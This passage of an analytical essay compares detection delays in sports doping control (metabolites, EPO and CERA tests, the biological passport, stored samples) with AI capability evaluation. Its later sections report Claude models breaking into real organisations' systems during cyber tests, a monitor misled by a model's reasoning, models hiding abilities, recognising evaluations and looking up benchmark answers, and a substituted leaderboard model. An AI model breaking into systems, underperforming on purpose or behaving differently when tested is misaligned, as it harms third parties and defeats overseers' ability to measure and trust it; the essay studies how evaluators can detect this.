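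This precision prevents many false matches, but a laboratory finds only the substances it searches for. The body turns a drug into other substances, called metabolites, and excretes very little ACP-105 unchanged. When the body adds one oxygen atom to the molecule, the mass rises to about 307.121 and the time in the column changes. A laboratory searching only for the original drug would miss this metabolite, even if the sample contained plenty of it. It would miss an entirely new drug for the same reason. *Drug substitutes* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in police laboratories, whose databases of known substances are difficult to keep up to date.

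Knowing the metabolites also gives testers more time to detect a drug. Broberg and colleagues gave ACP-105 to horses and found the drug itself in urine for 48 hours at most. They still found three of its metabolites after 96 hours, when they stopped collecting samples.

A laboratory can also record everything the instrument picks up and search the data for unexpected substances. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Recent Progress in Drug Doping and Gene Doping*, expect laboratories to use this non-targeted analysis more. But urine contains many harmless substances, so a chemist who finds an unfamiliar one still has to identify it. Lu and colleagues write that doping control remains "in a passive position" while chemists keep designing new drugs.

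### EPO, THG and CERA

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Doctors began treating anaemia with a manufactured version in the 1980s, and endurance athletes began misusing it (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*). According to *Erythropoietin*, a scientist's personal history of the field, a 1990 paper unintentionally encouraged dopers by reporting that EPO improved the exercise capacity of anaemic dialysis patients. At the 1994 Winter Olympics, Italian cross-country skiers won nine medals with red cells making up more than 50% of their blood. Such a high value raised a strong suspicion of doping, but it can't prove which drug, if any, an athlete has taken.

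Finding EPO in an athlete's urine doesn't prove doping, because the body makes its own. Testers had to show that some of it was manufactured, which they did with isoelectric focusing. In this method, an electric field pulls the molecules through a gel whose acidity changes steadily from one end to the other, and each form of EPO stops where its electric charges cancel out. *Progress in the Detection of Erythropoietin in Blood, Urine, and Tissue* (Yasuoka, Izumi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the natural and injected forms stop in different places. The laboratory then compares the resulting bands with those of a reference sample of manufactured EPO, as *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* describes.

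Testing for EPO began at the Sydney Olympics in 2000. If athletes could get the drug by the end of the 1980s, the lag was at least ten years. Laboratories knew about the drug throughout that time, and hospitals had plenty of it, but laboratories had no way to tell it from the natural hormone. Testosterone poses the same problem because the body also makes it, so laboratories now compare its carbon isotopes with those in the athlete's other steroids.

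Designer steroids were a different problem, because laboratories did not know they existed. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* describes two cases. In 2002, Catlin and colleagues found norbolethone, a steroid that no company had ever sold, in an athlete's urine. They recognised it from measurements made in the 1960s, when researchers had tried it on patients for reasons unrelated to doping control.

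Tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) followed in 2003. By the usual account, somebody gave the authorities a syringe containing traces of it, so chemists could study the drug without first finding it in urine. Researchers then tested it on yeast and confirmed that it strongly activates the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts. The length of the lag is uncertain because it is unclear when athletes started using THG. Without the syringe, laboratories might have kept missing it for years, because even with better standard tests they would not have known which masses to look for.

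The yeast test can also detect such drugs when their structure is unknown, because it reacts to anything that activates the receptor. This is useful because chemists can make an almost unlimited number of steroids by altering testosterone or progesterone. Researchers later combined the test with mass spectrometry to detect THG in human urine. But the body's own testosterone also activates the receptor, so a positive result only justifies further testing.

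The manufacturer of CERA, a later form of EPO, reportedly gave anti-doping scientists early help in preparing a test for it. CERA has a chain of polyethylene glycol attached to the hormone, so it stays in the body longer and patients need fewer injections. It is hard to establish how much time the manufacturer's help saved, because nobody knows how long the scientists would have taken alone. They were also building on the existing EPO test, so the help was not the only reason for a shorter lag.

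Having a test for CERA was not enough, because testers often collected the wrong kind of sample. Little CERA passes through the kidneys into urine, so blood is more suitable for finding it, as *A fast screening method for the detection of CERA* explains. Yet testers still collect mostly urine. *CERA Detection and Stability in Blood Versus Urine* reports that CERA made up 24% of the EPO-type drugs that the Lausanne laboratory found in 2024, and warns that athletes may exploit the shortage of blood tests. In 2017, 12 athletes tested positive for CERA at a single cycling race, the Vuelta a Costa Rica. The continuing use of CERA suggests that some athletes still expect to escape a test that has existed for years.

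### Getting reference samples sooner

A manufacturer can provide a reference sample of a drug before it reaches pharmacies. In *The net is closing in on cheats*, WADA's president writes that the agency alerts companies to the misuse of their products and asks them to report drugs in development that athletes might abuse. He says this gives the agency a "head start" in developing tests, but he gives no figures and has an interest in presenting the arrangement as a success.

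Such agreements are most useful for drugs with a legitimate medical market. Chlebowska and colleagues list several newer drugs of this kind that raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Roxadustat makes the body produce more EPO, and luspatercept helps immature red cells to develop. Their manufacturers have to disclose a lot to medical regulators anyway, so they give up little by sharing a sample. The makers of THG had good reason to keep it secret. SARMs fall in between. Companies developed many of them as medicines, and anybody can now buy them online, but as of 2021 no regulator had approved one.

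Even when laboratories have a drug, they may lack its metabolites. Chemists usually make these from simpler ingredients, purify them and check their structure, and working out how to do so can take a long time. Broberg and colleagues tried a quicker method, mixing ACP-105 with liver enzymes from horses and people, and also feeding it to a fungus that breaks down drugs in a similar way. They then compared the products with the metabolites in urine and blood from horses given the drug.

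The researchers tentatively identified 21 metabolites that the horses produced. Enzymes from horse liver made all three of the metabolites with one added oxygen atom, including the two that the researchers recommended as targets for urine tests. The fungus made one of those two and could produce it in larger quantities. WADA's laboratory standard allows laboratories to use metabolites made with liver enzymes as reference material, so they don't have to wait for a chemical supplier to sell them.

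This method still requires experiments on animals or people. The fungus made several similar substances, and the researchers knew which ones mattered only because they had samples from horses to compare. Progress on ACP-105 was slow in any case. Chemists described it in 2008, scientists worked out how it looks in a mass spectrometer in 2013, and Broberg and colleagues were still choosing the best targets for horse tests in 2021.

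Laboratories also continue to make reference samples for old drugs. *Evaluation of Different Detection and Identification Methods of Intact Tetrahydro‐Methyltestosterone Sulfate Metabolites* (Angelis, Goula and colleagues, 2026) is about metabolites that remain in the body long after someone has taken methyltestosterone. Laboratories could already detect these metabolites but had trouble identifying them to WADA's standard. The researchers made tiny quantities of six of the eight possible versions to establish which ones they were detecting. Reference samples like these can reduce the time between finding a suspicious signal and having a result that is reliable enough for a disciplinary case.

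Another source is the black market. In *Rapid Analysis of Sports Prohibited Substances in Black Market Pharmaceutical Products*, Henderson, Krug and colleagues (2026) tested a compact mass spectrometer that can analyse a pill or an oil outside a specialised laboratory in about five minutes. They tried it on 16 products known to contain prohibited drugs and 11 certified supplements. A trained person reading the results correctly identified 68% of the drugs, while software comparing them with a reference library identified 96%. Neither found a prohibited drug in any of the supplements.

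At first, the software also reported trenbolone, a steroid, in products that contained only forms of testosterone. Those forms break into a piece with the same mass as trenbolone, to the nearest whole unit. Henderson and colleagues removed the error by requiring a closer match for trenbolone. Their library held only nine reference substances, so it would not have identified a drug like THG. But investigators who seize an unfamiliar product at least have a concentrated sample to send to a full laboratory, as they had with the syringe.

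### Waiting for approval

A working method is not ready for use in disciplinary cases until other scientists have checked it. In Carnevali's *Can AI help detect doping in sports?*, Francesco Botrè, director of the WADA-accredited laboratory in Rome, says his laboratory has to publish a new method, wait for other scientists' comments and then wait for WADA's approval, while athletes go on doping. Publication also shows dopers what to avoid, and Botrè points out that they don't have to publish their own methods.

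He gives no estimate of how long approval takes, so its share of the lag is unknown. Some of that time is clearly well spent. *Avoid Falsely Accusing Female Athletes Who Use Levonorgestrel of Doping* reports an experiment with an emergency contraceptive that the body can turn into a prohibited metabolite. Every participant had the metabolite in her urine for at least a day. In one year, three samples at the Karolinska laboratory in Sweden contained it, which could have led to accusations against three innocent athletes. Staff could dismiss all three samples because they also looked for a second metabolite that comes from the contraceptive.

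Anti-doping agencies could secretly use a new method before it is approved to choose which athletes to test more often. They would still bring cases only with an approved method, or with the new one after its approval, so this would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof. The athletes chosen would be no worse off than under any other targeted testing. But a method that produced many false alarms would waste tests that could have caught somebody else.

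### Keeping samples for ten years

An agency that stores samples can test them again when a new method becomes available. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) reports that WADA's rules allow tests up to ten years after collection. By 2017, testers had retested around 1,100 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympic Games and caught about 100 athletes, who lost at least 75 medals.

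That is about one athlete for every 11 samples, whereas roughly one in 100 samples normally tests positive. Better methods must explain some of the difference, since these athletes were not caught the first time. However, an agency with limited money will re-test the samples it finds most suspicious, so the 1,100 re-tested samples are a poor guide to how many of the other athletes at those Games were doping.

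Storing samples lets the agency catch people who used a drug before a test existed, but it doesn't make the test arrive any sooner. If athletes start using a drug in 2026 and a test becomes available in 2031, the lag is still five years, but the agency can then test samples it stored in the meantime. The ten-year limit matters if the lag is very long. EPO was in use for at least ten years before the test, so the earliest samples would have passed the limit before anybody could examine them.

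Late punishment also doesn't repair all the damage. Athletes who should have won a medal get it years afterwards, without the ceremony or the sponsors. And a positive test doesn't automatically undo earlier results. Reuters' *Doping-Anti-doping system has 'stalled' as elite cheats slip through net* (2025) gives the example of the Kenyan runner Ruth Chepngetich, who received a three-year ban but keeps her marathon world record because she set it before her positive test.

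The prospect of a later test could discourage doping, but athletes seem to discount it. Westmattelmann and colleagues cite a study in which the risk of detection years later deterred doping half as much as the risk of detection soon after the sample was taken. In their own survey, 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes rated 14 measures against doping, and rated better detection methods highest. These ratings are opinions, and some may come from dopers, so they can't show how much any measure reduces doping.

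### The Athlete Biological Passport

All the methods so far look for a drug or its traces. The alternative is to look for the drug's effects. Botrè compares the first approach to finding the bullet and the second to finding the wound. WADA introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to track such effects over time. It records repeated measurements from the same person, so testers can notice a change without knowing which drug caused it. Similarly, an evaluator can measure a new capability without knowing what scaffold produced it.

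The passport for blood includes haemoglobin, the number of red blood cells and the share of reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells. One way to combine two of these measurements is the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

Suppose a rider normally has a haemoglobin of 145 and 1% reticulocytes. Her score is 145 − 60 × √1 = 85. She takes EPO for some weeks and then stops. The extra red cells remain in her blood, so her body makes fewer new ones. If her haemoglobin is now 160 and her reticulocytes have fallen to 0.49%, her score is 160 − 60 × √0.49 = 118. Either measurement alone might pass as normal for an athlete, but the combination is unusual, especially for somebody whose earlier scores were all near 85.

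A laboratory can use such a change to decide when to test the rider for particular drugs. The passport can also support a doping case without a positive drug test, so it is one of the few methods that could work on a new drug from its first day. The drug must change the blood in a recognisable way, though, so the passport would miss a new stimulant that did not affect red cells.

However, blood also changes for reasons other than doping. Training at altitude stimulates the body's own EPO, and hard exercise changes the amount of fluid in the blood. Đerek and colleagues describe two studies with different findings on how much athletes vary. In one, routine chemical measurements fluctuated more in athletes than in the general population. In the other, most blood-cell measurements in recreational endurance athletes varied about as much as in other people. Testers risk accusing innocent athletes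 if they underestimate natural variation, and missing dopers if they overestimate it.

Dopers can exploit that allowance by taking very small doses. If the rider raised her haemoglobin only to 149 and her reticulocytes fell to 0.9%, her score would be about 92, which is hard to tell from a normal fluctuation. Chlebowska and colleagues say the passport makes anti-doping tests more sensitive to such microdosing. Westmattelmann and colleagues say microdosing remains hard to prove even with the passport, which may mainly keep doping within limits. Both can be true, because the passport gives testers a better chance than a drug test that may only work for a few days, but a careful doper may still stay below the level that would lead to a case.

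Even that would be an achievement, since a smaller dose probably brings a smaller advantage and less danger to health, but it can't be seen in the number of positive tests.

The passport also helps with fraud that no chemical test can detect. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials replaced athletes' urine with clean samples collected months earlier. The tests caught none of the dozens of athletes who took part, and the scheme came to light because the head of the Russian laboratory described it. Wolfgang Maass, a computer scientist at Saarland University, has since developed software that looks for signs of a swap by comparing a sample with the athlete's earlier ones. He told Carnevali that the main difficulties were getting data and money. Botrè said that doping data are hard to collect ethically because researchers can't give volunteers mixtures of banned drugs.

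### How many dopers get caught?

WADA's figures show no clear improvement in the share of samples that test positive. The table combines WADA's figures from LawInSport's *WADA publishes 2018 Testing Figures Report* (2020), WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2023) and AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

| Year | Samples | Share with a prohibited substance |
|---|---|---|
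| 2017 | 322,050 | 1.43% |
| 2018 | 344,177 | 1.42% |
| 2019 | 278,047 | 0.97% |
| 2020 | 149,758 | 0.67% |
| 2022 | 256,770 | 0.77% |
| 2023 | 288,865 | 0.80% |

Henderson and colleagues contrast the 0.8% for 2023 with estimates that between 14% and 39% of elite athletes dope. Dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of dopers that tests catch, because the 0.8% is a proportion of samples, not of athletes. An athlete may give several samples a year, and each sample shows only what was in the body at that moment, while an estimate of prevalence may cover a whole year.

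A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of athletes dope during the year, that each of them would test positive on 15 days of it, and that testers arrive on random days. Even if the laboratory never made a mistake, the share of positive samples would be:

0.20 × 15/365 ≈ 0.8%

With three tests a year, the chance of catching a particular doper would be:

1 − (1 − 15/365)³ ≈ 12%

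So 0.8% of samples could mean that testers catch about one doper in eight each year. New metabolites at least doubled how long ACP-105 is detectable, and a doubling for other drugs would raise the yearly chance of catching a doper to about 23%. The inputs to this calculation are invented, and real dopers try to avoid days when they would test positive. Testers respond by choosing whom to test and sometimes by visiting between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., since some drugs become undetectable overnight.

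WADA's figure also covers samples from all kinds of sport, while the prevalence estimates concern elite athletes. Rates differ between countries too. In 2024, 3.6% of the samples that India's anti-doping agency tested were positive, compared with 0.2% of China's (Srivastava, 2025, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*). Doping may be more common in India, or the Indian agency may be better at choosing whom to test. Some positive results don't involve deliberate doping, since athletes can have medical permission or swallow a contaminated supplement. WADA's percentage also leaves out cases that rest only on the biological passport or on a witness.

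The estimates of prevalence are uncertain too. Westmattelmann and colleagues report about 14% from blood measurements, 1% to 15% from ordinary questionnaires and 10% to 62% from surveys with randomised responses. In a survey of that kind, chance determines which question an athlete answers, so nobody can tell what a "yes" from any one person means. Suppose that two-thirds of the athletes get a question about doping, and one-third a harmless question to which half of them will answer "yes". If 30% of all the answers are "yes", the estimated prevalence is:

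(0.30 − 1/3 × 0.50) / (2/3) = 20%

This protects athletes who admit to doping, which probably explains why such surveys produce higher figures than ordinary ones. But the calculation assumes that everybody follows the instructions. If some athletes answer without reading the question, or deny doping anyway, the result will be wrong by an unknown amount. Still, if 14% or more of athletes dope, most of them escape detection in a given year, unless testing works far better than the example assumes.

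### Has the system stalled?

David Howman was WADA's director general for 13 years and now chairs the Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles doping cases in athletics. In December 2025 he told a world conference on doping in Busan, South Korea, that "the system has stalled". In the speech, which the unit published as *AIU Intervention 2025 World Conference on Doping in Sport*, he said that elite athletes who dope deliberately were evading detection and that his own unit was not catching enough of them. He partly blamed agencies that test enough to comply with the rules but have no chance of catching a sophisticated doper. He asked for closer cooperation on research, more open data, and regular checks that WADA's standards help investigators.

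Howman had said much the same while running WADA. Racing and Sports' *Sport doping chief says more must be done* (2011) quotes him saying that testers were catching "the dopey dopers, but not the sophisticated ones". Shortly before the 2012 Olympics, he told reporters that tests caught 1% to 2% of athletes while more than one in ten were tempted to cheat. The Irish Times' *Wada chief warns of anti-doping fatigue* took this to mean that fewer than one doper in five got caught. That fraction has the same weakness as the later comparisons, and it also counts every tempted athlete as a doper. Still, his view has hardly changed in 14 years, despite the passport, the stored samples and more sensitive instruments.

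Reuters reports that the Athletics Integrity Unit's international cases rose from 62 in 2021 to 100 in 2024, and its national cases from 185 to 305. This doesn't contradict Howman, because a unit can catch more dopers every year and still miss most of them. But he has a reason to stress the problem, since his unit would benefit from the research and tools he is asking for.

WADA does not appear to have replied to the speech directly, but its current director general, Olivier Niggli, took a more favourable view when commenting on the 2023 figures. The Sports Examiner reports that sanctions rose by 19.9% that year, to 2,005, and quotes Niggli as calling the increase in violations "a positive sign that the system is catching more violators". He said this held even after allowing for the larger number of samples. For positive tests, however, most of the growth came from extra testing. Samples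 rose by 12.5% and positive results by 16.3%, so the share of samples that tested positive rose only from 0.77% to 0.80%, still little more than half the 2018 share.

Some of the strongest recent cases came from investigations. In a joint statement with WADA, World Athletics (2026) credited the agency's forensic work on Russian doping with laying the foundation for cases in athletics. The conference in Busan also adopted a new anti-doping code and standards for 2027 (Council of Europe, *World anti-doping code 2027 and international standards adopted in Busan*, 2025). Whether these meet Howman's request will depend on how agencies use them. The number of positive tests will be a poor measure of this, because it rises both when testers improve and when more athletes dope.

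## How far does the comparison with doping control hold?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between AI evaluation and doping control. Writers on AI oversight have usually looked to other fields. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical research, where independent reviewers monitor trials, and on civil aviation, where organisations must report safety incidents and share what they learn. It also warns that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about when an aircraft is safe to fly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows from industries with more mature assurance systems. Doping control is a useful comparison because delay in detection is one of its central problems, and each of its main remedies has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

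| Doping control | Nearest counterpart in AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pure sample of a drug | A model with a known enhancement | A drug has the same mass in every laboratory, but an enhancement's effect varies with the model and the task |
| A manufacturer's early help with a test | Early access to scaffolds and fine-tuning methods | Evaluators can use a working scaffold at once |
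| Urine and blood kept for up to ten years | Saved transcripts and archived weights | Evaluators can run archived weights with methods invented later |
| The Athlete Biological Passport | One system's scores over time | The scores do not show what customers add to the system |

### Reference samples and early help

A doping laboratory that has a pure sample of a drug knows exactly what to look for, but evaluators have no such signature for a capability. A model's score can also depend heavily on how it is run. Retained reasoning and compaction added about 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at one level of reasoning effort and more than 80 at another.

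A model with a known enhancement is more useful for checking the evaluators' own methods. *The Elicitation Game* hid abilities in models and then tried to restore them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning restored the hidden ability. Evaluators who rely on prompts can thus learn, before they test a real model with the same problem, that a low programming score may understate its ability.

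The comparison holds better for early help from manufacturers. Scientists who knew about CERA in advance still had to develop a test for it, but an evaluator who receives a working scaffold can start running it on existing tasks the same day. If a developer shares a scaffold four weeks before releasing it and the evaluation takes two weeks, the result is ready two weeks before the public can use the scaffold. But early help does not cover methods whose makers keep them secret, as the makers of THG did.

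### Searching old transcripts and re-testing old models

A transcript records what a system did in one run, much as a urine sample records what was in an athlete's body on one day. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 runs. Staff now knew what to look for, and by the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

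The search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

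The four incidents concerned how the models behaved, not a modification that made them more capable. But old transcripts can also reveal an ability that a score didn't reflect, as the logs of failed runs did for Palisade's researchers. Known incidents are useful for testing new detection methods too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the main incidents except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

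Evaluators need a model's weights to find out what it would have done with a scaffold that did not exist yet, because transcripts can't show this. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That could be much longer than the ten years for which anti-doping agencies can keep a sample.

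Outside evaluators can count on far less time to re-test a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 5 August 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1, exactly a year after the date in the model's technical name. The company acknowledges that researchers can't use retired models in comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, outside evaluators need Anthropic's permission to re-test a retired model.

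A positive re-test also means something different in the two fields. A positive result from an old urine sample shows that the athlete had the drug in their body when testers collected the sample, whereas a good result from an old model in a new scaffold shows only what somebody could do with the two together. The detection lag therefore runs from the scaffold's release. If the model came out in January 2025, the scaffold in January 2026 and the test result in July 2026, the lag is six months rather than the eighteen months since the model's release.

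Re-testing old models could replace some of the guesswork in setting a safety margin. Suppose that a model scored 20% on a set of hacking tasks with the methods of 2025 and scores 34% with those of 2026. If ten times more training compute adds 20 points on these tasks, the year's new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of:

10^(14/20) ≈ 5

An institute that repeated this every year on several archived models would learn how quickly enhancements improve, which existing surveys could estimate only roughly. Tasks written after an old model's training ended can't have been in its training data, so leaks are less of a problem. Newer models might still gain more from the enhancements than the archived ones did.

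### One system's scores over time

Evaluators can imitate the biological passport by repeating a fixed set of tasks with the same scaffold and settings. This should work better than the passport in one respect, because more runs let evaluators detect smaller changes. A rider's blood changes with altitude, training and illness, however many samples testers take. When a model's weights are fixed, much of the variation in its average score comes from the random choice of words, and running the tasks four times as many times halves that part of the variation.

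A product's scores are harder to interpret over longer periods, because the company may replace the model behind the name. AI systems also have no natural range, whereas human physiology limits how far haemoglobin can rise. If the length of the cyber tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 56% in three months (a factor of 2^(3/4.7)). The same rise would take a rider's haemoglobin from 145 to about 226 grams per litre, which would be clearly abnormal even without a passport. In an AI product, it may show only that the product kept up with its competitors.

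An athlete also has only one body, so if a rider takes a drug that affects her blood, testers can measure the change, whoever sold her the drug. But a customer's scaffold or fine-tuned copy does not affect the original model's scores, so evaluators could repeat their test on the original every week and see no change. Anti-doping agencies also know whom to test and where to find them. Westmattelmann and colleagues explain that elite athletes must report where they will sleep, train and compete on every day of the coming quarter. Nobody keeps a similar register of copies of a published model.

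Reports from the public could partly make up for this. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests using the systems for reporting side effects of medicines as a model for monitoring AI capabilities after release. A doctor can report an unexpected reaction without knowing its cause. Similarly, a company's security staff could report an attack that seemed beyond any known AI system, and evaluators could start looking for the scaffold behind it. This would shorten the noticing stage of the lag, although the first report might come only after someone had been harmed.

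### Adding the enhancement on purpose

Researchers can't freely give athletes banned drugs to see what happens, but AI evaluators can enhance a model themselves. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one purpose of this work as setting an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by fine-tuning a model or building a scaffold for it. Evaluators can measure the effect of a modification before anyone outside has used it, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

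Fine-tuning also helps if a model might be hiding an ability. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that even a deceptive model would find it hard to underperform on a task while researchers were training it on that task. To keep its score low, it would probably have to interfere with its own training.

The number of possible combinations limits this advantage. Five scaffolds, four fine-tuning methods and three token budgets make 60 versions of one model. At METR's usual 1,000 or so runs each, testing them all would take about 60,000 runs. Evaluators have to choose which versions to try, and they can't include methods they have never heard of.

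Evaluators also have to choose the tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions can be used to predict how a system will do on other questions from the same set. The system may do much better on real tasks, which do not come from that set. An evaluator who tries every available enhancement can therefore still underestimate the system's capability if the tasks are unsuitable.

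### How much evidence is enough?

Sport prohibits particular substances, so a confirmed positive test can be enough to start a case. But most modifications of AI systems are legitimate, so finding a scaffold is not evidence that its developer did anything wrong. The Enhanced Games, a competition planned for 24 May 2026, were closer to AI in this respect. According to Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* (2026), competitors could use some performance-enhancing drugs, and the founder promised medical screening beforehand and health monitoring during the event. Under such rules, a tester mainly needs to know what a drug does to the athlete.

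Even when evaluators look for cheating, their aim is to measure capability accurately. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. It cites tests by the company Scale AI in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Scale AI could improve the measurement without deciding whether the models had done anything wrong.

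An anti-doping agency can't avoid that decision, and a mistake may end an innocent athlete's career. BMJ's *Should we use AI to detect doping?* (2024) argues that a test with fewer errors can do athletes more harm, because a false accusation and a missed doper aren't morally equivalent. Suppose an old test accuses 10 innocent athletes and misses 100 dopers, while a new one accuses 20 and misses 50. Total errors fall from 110 to 70. But if a false accusation is as bad as ten missed dopers, the harm rises from the equivalent of 200 missed dopers to 250.

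In AI, a missed capability is usually the worse mistake. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the alarm may be false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed doper, an anti-doping agency should be at least 95% sure before it brings a case. But an AI developer should start protecting its model once there is a 10% chance that the model has a capability, if missing that capability would be nine times as bad as a false alarm.

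The lower standard saves time. Suppose that evaluators see a 5% chance that a new scaffold makes a system dangerous, and that each test result pointing to danger multiplies the odds by four. One such result raises the probability to about 17%, which is enough for the developer to act. Reaching 95% takes five in a row. If each test takes two weeks, the developer can act after two weeks instead of the ten that the standard for a doping case would require. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If all five used the same faulty task, the last four would add little evidence.

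The standard of evidence should also depend on how the result will be used. A developer can add monitoring on weak evidence and remove it later. Fining a company for breaking a safety framework requires evidence closer to the standard in sport, because it is an accusation of misconduct. Even a mild response burdens legitimate users if false alarms are frequent.

### Systems that recognise the test

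An AI system may be able to recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it. Doping control has no equivalent problem when a laboratory analyses a urine sample, although an athlete may try to avoid the test. Two published comparisons deal with this difference.

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluating AI agents with analysing malware. Security researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them from doing damage. Some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox and act harmless if they find any. An agent with tools could find similar signs by reading nearby files, checking the time or trying to reach the network. The argument requires only that an agent's behaviour can depend on signs of a test, which might happen through ordinary training. Aonzo and colleagues do not claim that AI agents are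 malware, or even that they have stable goals.

Running the same evaluation more often doesn't shorten the lag with such a system. Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several harnesses, reporting the worst case (for a dangerous capability, the highest score), and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of recognising any one harness and hides an ability whenever it does. If the chances are independent, it will recognise all five harnesses in a set, and hide the ability in all of them, only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If every harness contains the same giveaway, the figure stays at 80%. Five harnesses also take five times as many runs, so evaluators may get their first full result later, though it is more likely to be right.

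*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) takes its comparison from car emissions. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and adjusted the engine to pollute less during them than on the road. A study from West Virginia University documented the difference in 2014, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015. More frequent laboratory tests would have given the same favourable result. Regulators now compare laboratory measurements with those taken on the road.

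Ferrara defines an AI system as having a defeat device if some feature of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system's behaviour changes with that feature, and the change is undeclared and makes the test result more favourable. One of his examples is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version to LMArena, a leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons of models, and released a different version to the public. The experimental version briefly ranked second. LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy a few days later and said it had expected Meta to interpret its rules differently. For an evaluator, this is more like receiving a sample from the wrong athlete than like missing a new drug. Evaluators can detect the substitution by comparing the two versions' outputs.

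To find less obvious cases, Ferrara proposes keeping the task fixed and changing one kind of clue at a time:

- the wording and format of the prompt
- technical information sent with the request
- the apparent identity of the user
- the resemblance to known benchmarks
- signs of monitoring

If the results change sharply with one kind of clue, evaluators know where to look next. They can run the test through a publicly available service, without access to the weights. Ferrara proposes the method but reports no trial of it. It would miss a system that reacts to a clue outside the five groups.

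Evaluators can make a simpler comparison between a model's scores on the developer's chosen benchmarks and its scores on tasks the developer has not seen. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported, but weaker on tasks CAISI had selected in advance and held back. CAISI judged the model about eight months behind the leading American models. The difference need not mean that the model recognised a test, since a developer can also choose favourable benchmarks or train for them. Whatever the cause, held-back tasks can expose an inflated score in the first round of testing.

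The doping comparison fits the known delays better than these two do, because neither Naptime's gains nor Palisade's depended on a model recognising a test. But a system that successfully hid an ability would not appear among the known cases. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the model has some of the information it would need to behave differently in evaluations, but not that it does so.

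Checking whether an AI model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use requires a record of ordinary use. Ferrara notes that current evaluations rarely include such a baseline. The university researchers could measure Volkswagen's emissions on the road, but the company that runs an AI model usually controls the records of what its customers do with it. Outside evaluators would need the company to share those records, with protection for customers' privacy, before they could make a similar comparison.
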